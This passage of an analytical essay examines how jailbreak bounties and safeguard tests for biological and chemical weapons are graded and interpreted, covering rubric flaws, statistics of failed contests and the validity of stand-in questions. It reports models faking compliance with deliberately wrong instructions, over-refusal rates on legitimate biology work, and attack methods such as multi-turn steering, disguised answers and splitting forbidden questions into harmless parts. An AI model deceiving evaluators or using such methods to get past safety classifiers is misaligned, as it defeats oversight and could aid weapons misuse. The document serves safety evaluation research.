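The jailbreak group also had technical trouble at first with the model and the tool. Anthropic gave them a third day to make up for it, helped anyone who reported errors, and confirmed that the tool could produce relevant answers about virology. Even so, some of the group's poor performance may have come from the tool being awkward to use rather than from worse answers. An attacker who had built the jailbreak would probably use it more skilfully.

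Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks do this much damage. It tested only one, and the trial ended with a written plan rather than laboratory work.

### When the unguarded model is wrong

A more basic weakness of rubric grading is that the rubric is built from the unguarded model's answers, so it can include that model's mistakes. Suppose the helpful-only bread model wrongly gives 130°C as the baking temperature for sourdough in four of its five answers. The rubric will then list 130°C as correct, and a jailbroken answer will earn a point for repeating the mistake but not for giving the correct temperature of 230°C.

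A jailbroken answer can show that a safeguard failed without showing that anyone got useful help. This distinction matters most in early tests, because the weaker models being tested may write long, confident instructions that would fail at the first step.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rubric scores depart from the real quality of answers. The researchers used a language model to insert realistic mistakes into good answers to chemical-weapons questions, such as a changed temperature or steps in the wrong order. The rubrics detected only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes.

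They also applied the method to harmless chemistry, using expert-checked procedures from a journal. The published procedures contained about 40 per cent of the expected keywords, roughly the same as answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model than the one used to make the key. Answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82 per cent. The rubrics mostly measured how closely a text resembled the output of a strong language model, so correct procedures written differently lost points.

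Chemical-weapons experts compared 120 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair that was more likely to work. Rubric scores matched their choices 75 per cent of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched them 72 per cent of the time, a difference of about four pairs. Rubric scores are therefore some guide to an answer's quality, but not a much better one than its length.

A model can also give wrong instructions on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking compliance. Some models often faked compliance by giving instructions that sounded dangerous but contained deliberate errors, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. When the researchers told models to write such instructions, the results fooled every grader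 that judged only the text, and more capable models generally wrote better fakes.

A model can appear to give real instructions while deliberately getting them wrong, which complicates even the modest claim that a matching answer shows a failed safeguard. A classifier that let the text through still missed something it was meant to block, but the model's own training may have worked, since the model withheld the real instructions. The researchers could detect the deliberate errors by using probes to read the models' internal activity, but outside testers usually have no access to that activity.

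### Better graders

Several newer methods are designed to measure whether an answer is correct as well as detailed. Kaunismaa and colleagues developed one called anchored comparison. It divides a task into three or four subgoals and has a strong model compare the tested answer with reference answers on each. The score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references don't have to be correct, because the judge can detect errors in either text.

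Anchored comparison agreed with the experts on 88 per cent of the pairs and detected 50.9 per cent of the planted mistakes. That is a large improvement on rubrics, but it still misses about half the planted mistakes, and its judge is a language model that may report faults that aren't there or overlook real ones.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe a system that splits an answer into steps, checks each step with a web search, and works out which steps have to come before others. It then estimates whether someone could follow the whole procedure. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22 and 51 per cent of the sampled answers that earlier graders had counted as successful jailbreaks.

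To test whether graders detect steps in the wrong order, Wu and colleagues rearranged harmless how-to instructions so that at least one step came too early. StrongREJECT, a widely used grader that rates how specific and convincing an answer is, changed its verdict on only 1.5 per cent of the instructions it had originally passed, while the new system changed its verdict on 61 per cent.

It is far from reliable, though. It counted 42 per cent of 154 answers that models had deliberately got wrong as successes, compared with 57 to 96 per cent for the five alternatives. It may also do worse on weapons questions, since a web search can't confirm details that responsible sources don't publish.

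The choice of grader can change a result even when nobody checks correctness. Mu ran six common graders on the same answers and compared their results with human labels. The best, JADES, divides the question into parts and scores each one. It matched the human labels on 92 per cent of the answers in one dataset and 95 per cent in the other. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse on the harder dataset, where people rejected more than a third of the answers it had marked as successful. A researcher who switched between these graders could report a big improvement in a safeguard that hadn't changed.

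OpenAI has replaced the pass mark with a score to maximize. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that trains against OpenAI's models. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the model's answer comes to a *maximally harmful* one. The attacker tries to raise that score as far as it can, even after it passes half.

They also rejected two kinds of attack that gamed the score. The first already contained the forbidden content and asked only for something like a translation, so the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The second didn't resemble a plausible conversation. Rejecting the first kind would have stopped participants in the public challenge from earning credit for text they had supplied themselves. But someone still has to decide what the maximally harmful answer contains, and if a model that is weak in chemistry writes it,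 the earlier problem returns.

Expert graders can supply knowledge that the model lacks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, describes a monitor that sorts biology answers by how dangerous they are. Biology experts labelled every example in a deliberately difficult test set and checked their labels against one another. The monitor caught 84 per cent of the content it was meant to catch, and 65 per cent of its alarms were correct. But the experts were judging whether an answer belonged to a forbidden category, which is closer to the second outcome than to the fourth.

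*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 46 technical specialists and 32 people with expertise in terrorism, organised crime or related operations grade complete attack plans. None of them knew whether the author of a plan had used a model. This precaution is important because a grader who expects models to be dangerous might read a plan more generously after learning that a model had helped.

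There are too few experts to read the hundreds of thousands of exchanges in a public contest. A sensible compromise is to let an automated grader discard the obvious failures and have experts read the answers that pass, without telling them which came from a guarded model. The experts could then catch most of the reworded questions and padded answers that succeeded in the first bounty. They would still only be predicting whether the instructions work, and their predictions may be wrong for unfamiliar procedures.

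## What a bounty shows when few or none succeed

Better grading helps settle what counts as a break, but a contest can still end without one. That may mean the safeguard is very hard to break, or that too few skilled people spent enough time on it. The number of failed attempts puts an upper limit on how likely an attempt is to succeed, but only if the attempts are similar.

### The limit that failures set

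Suppose every participant has the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, and nobody's result affects anyone else's. The chance that all n participants fail is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a contest without a winner would be a fluke. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make the fluke rarer than 5 per cent, which gives a simple approximation:

highest plausible p ≈ 3 ÷ n

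Anthropic's first bounty had 183 active participants and no universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on each participant's chance of success is 3 ÷ 183, or about 1.6 per cent. The true chance could be far lower, but even 1.6 per cent would be a problem for a product with millions of users. At that rate, about 16 of every 1,000 people like these participants would succeed, and any one of them could post the jailbreak for others to copy.

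The same formula works for hours. Participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, so the limit is 3 ÷ 4,720, or about one success per 1,600 hours. The low estimate of 3,242 hours gives a limit of about one per 1,100.

These limits differ for a determined attacker. If someone works for 200 hours, or five full-time weeks, their chance of success is at most 1.6 per cent when we count by person, but could be as high as 12 per cent when we count by hour. Both figures come from the same contest, and neither is reliable, because people differ in skill and an attacker's fortieth hour is more productive than the first.

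### Why fifty people for an hour aren't one person for fifty

Four people answered all eight questions in the public challenge of February 2025, which gives some idea of how long success takes. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. The average participant spent about 11 hours.

If every hour carried the same chance of success, some of the winners would probably have finished early. If a quarter of all the hours in the challenge came from people who had already worked for 33 hours, the chance that all four successes would come from those hours would be 0.25^4, or about 0.4 per cent.

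The rules explain part of this pattern, since participants had to answer the questions in order. But progress was slow even near the end. Participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Attackers evidently build on what they have learned, so the results of someone who gives up after five hours are weak evidence of what a more persistent person could do.

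This considerably weakens the result of the first bounty. Participants spent 4,720 hours in total, so at most 143 people could have worked for 33 hours or more, and probably far fewer did. If 40 did, their failure would still be consistent with a persistent attacker having up to about a 7 per cent chance of success. The 33-hour figure comes from a different set of classifiers, so this is a rough guide at best.

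What a bounty shows also depends on the participants' skill. The first bounty mixed newcomers with experienced red-teamers, so the upper limit of 1.6 per cent applies to their average chance of success. If only ten participants were as good as the best attackers elsewhere, their failure would still be consistent with a success chance of up to 26 per cent for an attacker that skilled.

### Comparing four sets of classifiers

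In a later series of contests, Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Some attacks succeeded, which makes it possible to compare the safeguards.

The older system, like the 2025 design, has separate classifiers for questions and answers. Attackers had learned to disguise answers and to scatter a request across harmless-looking text. The exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, makes both tricks harder but costs 50 per cent more to run. The two-stage system cuts the cost by having a small model screen everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.

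The production system replaces the small model with a probe inside the main model. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't raise an alarm. About 5.5 per cent of real traffic looks suspicious enough to go to a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5 for a second check. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

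Combining a probe with a separate classifier helps because they tend to miss different attacks. The production system adds only 3.5 per cent of the computation that the older one added.

Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are breaks that get a model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table adds a 95 per cent interval to each rate, calculated as if breaks occurred independently and at a constant rate.

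| System | Model it guarded | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

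The intervals are wide because the counts are small. For example, a system that averages 5.6 breaks per contest would have one or none in about 2.5 per cent of contests. One break in 198,000 queries is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 28 breaks per million queries, well above the older system's measured rate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system's results as the strongest of the four. It had the lowest measured rate, but the counts can't establish that it is the most robust. If it and the older system were equally easy to break, and their 14 breaks fell at random across all their queries, the production system would get one or none about 15 per cent of the time. If the one person who broke it had failed, that figure would have been 4 per cent.

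There is better evidence that the three newer systems as a group improved on the older one. Together they had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. If all four systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour about 4.5 per cent of the time. This moderately supports checking questions and answers together, which all three newer systems do. The support would be stronger if the researchers had planned this comparison in advance. We can't tell from the counts which of the three newer systems is best.

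Universal jailbreaks were rarer still. Four attacks on the older system and one on the exchange classifier answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody did this on the production system in about 1,736 hours of work. But if that system had been no better than the older one, the 198,000 queries sent to it would have produced only about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a one-in-three chance of producing none. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the production system is better.

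The time attackers needed doesn't establish which system is stronger either. The one serious break of the production system took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no other system lasted as long before its first serious break. But the fastest of 13 breaks will usually be faster than a lone break, even if the systems are equally strong. The four universal jailbreaks of the older system took an average of 27 hours by their finders' own accounts, while the one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

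#### Changes between the contests

The contests also differed in ways the intervals don't reflect. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading rubrics, for practice. It raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and added a bonus of 5 per cent for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail in an unguarded model's answer. These changes should have helped or encouraged attackers, which makes the later results more impressive.

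Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. When queries are free, people may send more careless ones, which lower the measured rate of breaks without making the safeguard stronger. In the production contest, participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, roughly two a minute, so most queries can't have been carefully designed new attacks.

The two-stage and production contests used the refined rules, so they make the fairest comparison. If the two systems were equally robust, the production system would have had at most one break about half the time.

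A count of breaks also ignores how much each jailbreak degrades the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions with known answers, using two attacks of the kind that beat the older system. The model normally got 74 per cent right, but only 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. It therefore lost about 56 and 34 per cent of its accuracy, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. The difference worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

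### The experts who weren't in the contest

Nobody in the bounty fully defeated the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This is the clearest example of what a contest without a winner can miss. The participants sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreaks, so the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of about five per million queries. That limit may well be correct for those participants, but it doesn't apply to a few experts with better tools, and a safeguard against determined attackers must also withstand them.

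Bounties have trouble attracting the best attackers. These people have jobs, some work for organisations that test models under separate agreements, and others may refuse to keep their findings secret. Companies also choose whom to admit. Anthropic (2025) made its spring contest invitation-only so that it could answer submissions promptly, but this excluded skilled attackers it had not invited.

Government testers work under very different conditions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American and British institutes could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to increasingly well-guarded versions. They saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the specific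 requests that the safeguards were supposed to block.

With this help, the government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. The testers also built software that repeatedly refines an attack, and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

These successes show that universal jailbreaks existed, but not how quickly a real attacker would get through, because a criminal is unlikely to have the classifiers' scores or Anthropic's internal documents. A bounty can help estimate how hard such jailbreaks are to find without inside knowledge, which is more useful to know than whether the safeguard is unbreakable.

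The British institute has also broken OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's biological safeguards may be stronger. But the fastest finisher in Anthropic's public challenge needed 33 hours, so the effort required depends on both the attacker and the target.

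Automation makes the number of human hours even harder to interpret. In its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI reports running automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Such searches can try far more attacks than a bounty, but a failed search rules out only the kinds of attack the software could generate, and a person might try something quite different.

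### What the rewards pay for

Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to win the $26,000 top reward in its 2025 bounty would earn $520 an hour.

Only participants who succeed earn that rate. Most don't succeed, and they can't know in advance whether they will. The first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. The public challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour. A professional who can earn several times as much elsewhere has little financial reason to enter unless they expect to do far better than average.

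Some people take part for the challenge or the reputation, so low pay doesn't make a contest worthless. But Anthropic, which hires companies to watch black markets for jailbreaks, said in May 2025 that evidence that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its rewards might undermine its bounty. It might raise the payments in that case, or if too few people took part.

The company also suspects that few outsiders are motivated to attack its classifiers, because the classifiers block only a narrow set of topics. Someone who wants a model to write violent fiction, for example, doesn't need to defeat a weapons classifier. If the company is right, fewer jailbreaks will circulate, which is good for safety, but the absence of public jailbreaks may reflect a lack of interest as well as the classifiers' strength.

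#### OpenAI's contests

OpenAI has run similar contests for several models. Its first biological bounty, for ChatGPT agent, used ten questions about biological and chemical safety. OpenAI would pay $25,000 for the first universal prompt that got the model to answer all ten, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. It offered the same top reward for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with five questions and again offered $25,000 to the first winner. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a version of the company's programming tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

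The rules for GPT-5.5 required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, which is a demanding version of universality. An attacker who has one general method but adapts the wording to each question might get all the forbidden answers and still not qualify for the main prize, though OpenAI could give a smaller award. A contest without a winner would therefore be weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it sounds. However, Anthropic's contests had eight questions, so in that respect OpenAI's was easier to win.

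Paying only the first winner also discourages anyone who expects strong competition. Suppose an attacker is certain to find a jailbreak within 50 hours but has only a one-in-five chance of being first. The expected reward from a $25,000 prize is then $5,000, or $100 an hour. By comparison, OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in its software, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the new reward for a biological jailbreak.

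OpenAI appears not to have published the outcome of any of its biological contests. When it announced the permanent programme, it didn't say how many people had taken part in the earlier contests, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone succeeded, because OpenAI might have raised it to attract better attackers after nobody won, or to get more jailbreaks after the contest produced useful ones. These contests may have helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, but outsiders can't use them as evidence that the safeguards work.

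### What Cisco counted as success

In July 2026, reports appeared that the networking and security company Cisco had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. This seems hard to reconcile with contests in which people worked for 30 or 50 hours.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the testers were trying to get. Digital Trends says they got "potentially dangerous answers" about biological weapons by gradually steering the conversation. Neither that article nor the one by Constantin mentions a pass mark, a list of questions that one method had to get the model to answer, or a comparison with an unguarded model. In the bread company example, getting the model to reveal an oven temperature might count as a success for Cisco, while Anthropic's contests required detailed recipes for most or all of what the bakery makes.

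Constantin also reports, under a headline about biological weapons, that attacks on 15 models succeeded between 8 and 88 per cent of the time. That range almost certainly describes a much broader set of tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's own report from May, gives multi-turn success rates of 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for 15 models from the same five companies. Those tests covered many kinds of harm, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions.

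Conley and Chang used yes-or-no labels for whether each attempt achieved the attacker's goal. The labels came from an earlier stage of Cisco's testing, and they did not recheck them. They warn readers not to treat the results as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate". They also chose many of the prompts because those prompts were likely to work, and they tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add.

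Their results are more useful for comparing types of attack. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2 per cent of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11 per cent of attempts in longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 3 and 25 per cent. Three of Amazon's models, however, resisted attacks better in longer conversations. A developer who tests only single prompts could therefore badly misjudge how well a model resists a persistent user.

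The percentages may understate how often persistent attackers succeed, because Cisco counted each attempt separately. It ran 6,986 attempts in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher than the share of attempts that succeeded.

Cisco's tests don't contradict the results of Anthropic's bounties. They show that persistent users can get some forbidden material from leading models without much trouble, but not that anyone can get reliable, detailed answers to a whole series of weapons questions in five turns.

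### Secrecy and checking

Testers have good reasons to keep some results secret. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, showed the New York Times some of his conversations with several chatbots but considered others too dangerous to share. A published jailbreak could likewise help thousands of people get past a model's safeguards before the developer fixes the weakness.

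OpenAI's agreement with GPT-5.5 testers went further, covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who thought the contest was too easy to pass, or that OpenAI had wrongly rejected a jailbreak, couldn't publicly explain why. Jailbreaks also fall outside the company's public safety bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), so researchers have to apply for the private contests.

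People who don't want to work under such terms can go to the press. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that experts shared more than a dozen worrying conversations with the Times. This gets around a company's control over what becomes public, but it is a poor way to measure a safeguard because journalists receive the alarming conversations and readers don't learn how many attempts the model refused.

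Companies could have the opposite bias. Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of surviving each contest, and its developer runs ten. About five will end without a winner, and if the developer announces only those, the safeguard will seem never to have failed. Outsiders therefore can't interpret one result without knowing about the other contests.

Most of the numbers outsiders need to interpret a bounty's results are harmless to publish. A company can report how many people took part, how long they worked, how many questions they had to answer and how many succeeded, without revealing any questions or attacks. Anthropic has published nearly all of this for its main contests, including embarrassing results such as the universal jailbreak in its public challenge. This lets others calculate that some of its claimed improvements could be due to chance. OpenAI has little security argument for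 withholding the same figures.

Counts alone don't show whether the questions were hard enough or the grading was fair. To check this, someone outside the company has to see the confidential material, and government institutes are well placed to do so because they already handle secret information. But even they can't always complete their checks. After the British institute broke GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

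## Whether results on stand-in questions hold for real ones

Even a fair bounty with published counts tests a safeguard only on the questions in the contest, and a weapon builder would ask different ones. To conclude that the safeguard would stop the weapon builder too, a developer has to accept four premises:

- The safeguard treats real requests as it treats the stand-ins.
- Real requests are no easier to disguise than the stand-ins.
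- The test questions cover what an attacker would need to know.
- The system that testers attacked is the system that the public uses.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent (0.8^4). If any premise is false, the test gives much less reason to expect the safeguard to work, although it still might.

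### Whether the safeguard treats both alike

Testers can check this by attacking a single system with requests about several kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. Testers who used those other requests as stand-ins would have underestimated the time needed to break the biological safeguard by a factor of about 30.

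AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two reasons for such gaps. Developers add monitoring models that cover only one kind of misuse, and they can block a subject more strictly if it has few legitimate uses.

The research organisation FAR.AI found a similar pattern in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading models on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in a field. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 attacks that an experienced red-teamer designed were universal in at least one field, but none was universal in biology. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in any field.

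The test found no universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but this may be partly because the grader missed 33 per cent of the successful biological jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. Still, the same method found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the previous model, Grok 4.3, so the biological safeguard probably did improve. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

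Results from the industry group MLCommons are more favourable to the premise. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe answers to 1.56 per cent of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31 per cent of those about sexual content, a thirteenfold difference. Under attack, the rates for all kinds of harm were between 14.78 and 22.66 per cent. Jailbreaks evidently removed most of the differences between kinds of harm, probably because they mainly defeated refusal training, which covers many subjects. AISI and FAR.AI also faced classifiers that cover only a few subjects.

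The levelling isn't universal, though. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied the conditions under which models received harmful requests. Models kept blocking 67 per cent of requests about terrorism but only 12 per cent of those about malicious software.

Results on stand-in questions may not hold for real ones, even when both come from the same field. Most testers use milder questions from the field they are testing, where a safeguard should behave more consistently than it does across fields such as malware and biology. But AISI found uneven coverage within single categories of misuse too, and some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak.

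Refusal rates also vary widely among biology requests that look legitimate. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 models on eight kinds of protein-design work and found that a model's overall refusal rate poorly predicted its rate on any one kind. Recent Claude models, for example, refused just under half of the requests for data-analysis scripts but 70 to 100 per cent of the requests for design work.

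One might expect safeguards to be stricter with more dangerous requests. If so, a safeguard that held on mild stand-in questions would also hold on severe real ones, and tests with stand-ins would tend to underestimate its strength. Timm and colleagues partly share this expectation, and avoided extreme scenarios in their own questions because safeguards may detect those more easily.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) casts doubt on whether results on stand-in questions hold for real ones. It paired routine biology tasks with red-team tasks, and nearly every system tested refused the routine ones more often. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on red-team tasks. Systems that refused more tasks of one kind usually refused more of the other. Stand-ins might therefore rank systems correctly but mislead readers about how much dangerous material each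 system blocks.

### Why a good classifier may block only two-thirds of a test

The two best-known public question sets show how hard it is to interpret a blocking rate. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in three fields, according to *SciHazard* (2026). The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology. Both sets leave out the most hazardous material so that researchers can share the questions.

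Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on both sets and on two collections of its own. It counted a request as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the answer.

| Requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP | 64.6% |
| VCT | 72.3% |
| Requests from an internal trial of attack planning | 100% |
| 25 expert-written biology questions, altered by known jailbreaks | 99.7% |

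Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in WMDP or VCT, since both are deliberately mild, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the safeguards failed. Suppose the bread company tests its classifier on a baking exam with 100 questions, of which only 60 ask for something the bread rule forbids. A perfect classifier would block only those 60. One that blocked 95 would get a higher score, but it would wrongly block at least 35 permitted questions, such as how yeast works.

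But a score of 60 could also come from a bad classifier that blocks 30 forbidden questions and 30 innocent ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to decide in advance which questions the classifier should block. Anthropic published no such target for WMDP or VCT, so outsiders can't tell whether 64.6 per cent is too low, too high or about right.

A set of mild questions can't test a safeguard if the model already answers nearly all of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of WMDP questions without refusing. These models had refusal training but not the classifiers that later guarded Opus 4. A high success rate for a jailbreak on these questions would therefore not have shown that the jailbreak worked. The same questions are a more useful test of the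 classifiers, which did block many of them.

The 100 per cent figure is the best evidence in the table that the classifiers recognise real requests, since it comes from people who were trying to plan an attack. But participants in Anthropic's planning trials had typically used a model without safeguards, so they had little reason to hide what they wanted. The result therefore supports the premise that the classifiers cover the right subject, but it is little evidence of whether they would recognise the same requests in disguise.

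### Some questions are easier to disguise

Results in Anthropic's first bounty depended heavily on the question. At the half-detail standard, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. The testers, classifiers and pass mark were the same, so most of this sevenfold difference must come from the questions and how people approached them. Sharma and colleagues advise testers to choose questions that malicious actors would need answered. Anthropic repeated the point in May 2025, warning that a safeguard may be weaker than the test suggests if an attacker's questions are easier to jailbreak than the test questions.

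The variation matters especially in a contest where participants must get answers to every question, because the difficulty then depends heavily on the hardest one. If Sharma and colleagues had replaced their most resistant question with another easy one, someone might have had a better chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A real project could also include a question harder than any of the ten, which would make the safeguard stronger than it looked. We can't tell whether the safeguard is stronger or weaker than it looked without knowing how a real attacker's questions compare with those ten.

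Harmful questions are probably easiest to disguise when they resemble ordinary work. Timm and colleagues tried to keep such questions out of one of their two sets. For instance, a question about getting a gun for attacking a crowd becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun once the user leaves out the purpose. They asked experts whether each request would still be harmful however politely someone worded it, and revised those that would not. The experts largely agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear material, and hacking, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous methods overlap more with industry and teaching.

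This makes scoring much less ambiguous, because an answer to such a request is almost certainly a failure of the safeguard. It also removes some of the requests that real attackers could disguise most easily. The requests in the other set have an obvious harmful purpose, so safeguards should recognise them even more easily. Both sets may therefore make a safeguard look better than it is, even though Timm and colleagues then hid the requests inside jailbreaks.

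Answering a single request that has an innocent version often gives away only information that many honest people need. A developer could point this out, but it is less reassuring for a series of such requests.

### The questions that nobody can share

The most informative test would use the questions a real attacker would ask. But the closer a test question is to one of these, the more it reveals about how to build a weapon, and the more dangerous it is to give to testers.

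Researchers have found partial ways around this besides using milder questions. Brown and colleagues wrote more dangerous questions and share them only under controlled access. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones, so nobody has to publish dangerous answers. The researchers acknowledge that this method overestimates the danger if models know less about weapons than about ordinary science.

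Developers can also use software to test safeguards against dangerous questions without showing the questions to any outsider. Anthropic had a biology expert write 25 questions of the kind it expected an attacker to ask, then used many known jailbreak techniques to turn them into about 10,000 prompts. Its classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7 per cent of cases.

Anthropic first discarded any alteration so complex that a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, couldn't answer the altered question. This was reasonable because an attacker gains nothing from a prompt the model can't understand. Without the filter, thousands of useless prompts could have made the blocking rate higher or harder to interpret. But the filter depends on what the model could understand at the time, and the remaining prompts still used only known techniques.

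The classifiers could also block 99.7 per cent of prompts and still be open to a universal jailbreak, a single alteration that works on every question. With 10,000 prompts, that rate leaves about 30 unblocked. If Anthropic applied 400 alterations to each of the 25 questions, a universal jailbreak would account for only 25 of those 30. Nothing suggests that this happened, and some of the 30 answers may have been useless. To rule it out, a developer would have to publish the highest success rate of any one technique as well as the average.

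#### Covering the whole project

Twenty-five good questions may not cover the part of a project where an attacker most needs help. Red-teamers can make this worse by concentrating on the topics they find easiest. To prevent this, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests sorting requests into categories and scoring the red team by its worst category, so that a team that answered nine questions about flour and none about ovens would score zero.

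That scoring rule keeps testers from neglecting a listed category, but it can't reveal one that nobody thought of. In May 2025, Anthropic assumed that an attacker would pursue roughly the kinds of weapon its classifiers were built to cover, and said its protection was weaker against other approaches. It had consulted biosecurity specialists and thought the assumption highly likely to capture most of the risk. The details of its threat models are secret, so outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic about how well its questions cover the threats.

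### Requests that look harmless one at a time

An attacker may not need to ask any of the forbidden questions. Someone who wants the bread recipe could ask how yeast behaves in warm rooms, how much water flour absorbs and how hot a kitchen oven gets. Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they might be enough to bake a loaf. A classifier that stops every direct request for a recipe could still allow all three questions.

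Brown and colleagues give the real example of a man who used ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked it whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but didn't ask how to build a bomb.

To study such cases, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a strong, guarded model would refuse and a weaker, unguarded model couldn't answer. They had a language model rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered about 4,800 candidates down to 50 in biology. The simulated attacker used the weak model to split each question into innocent-looking parts, asked the strong model each part, and combined the answers.

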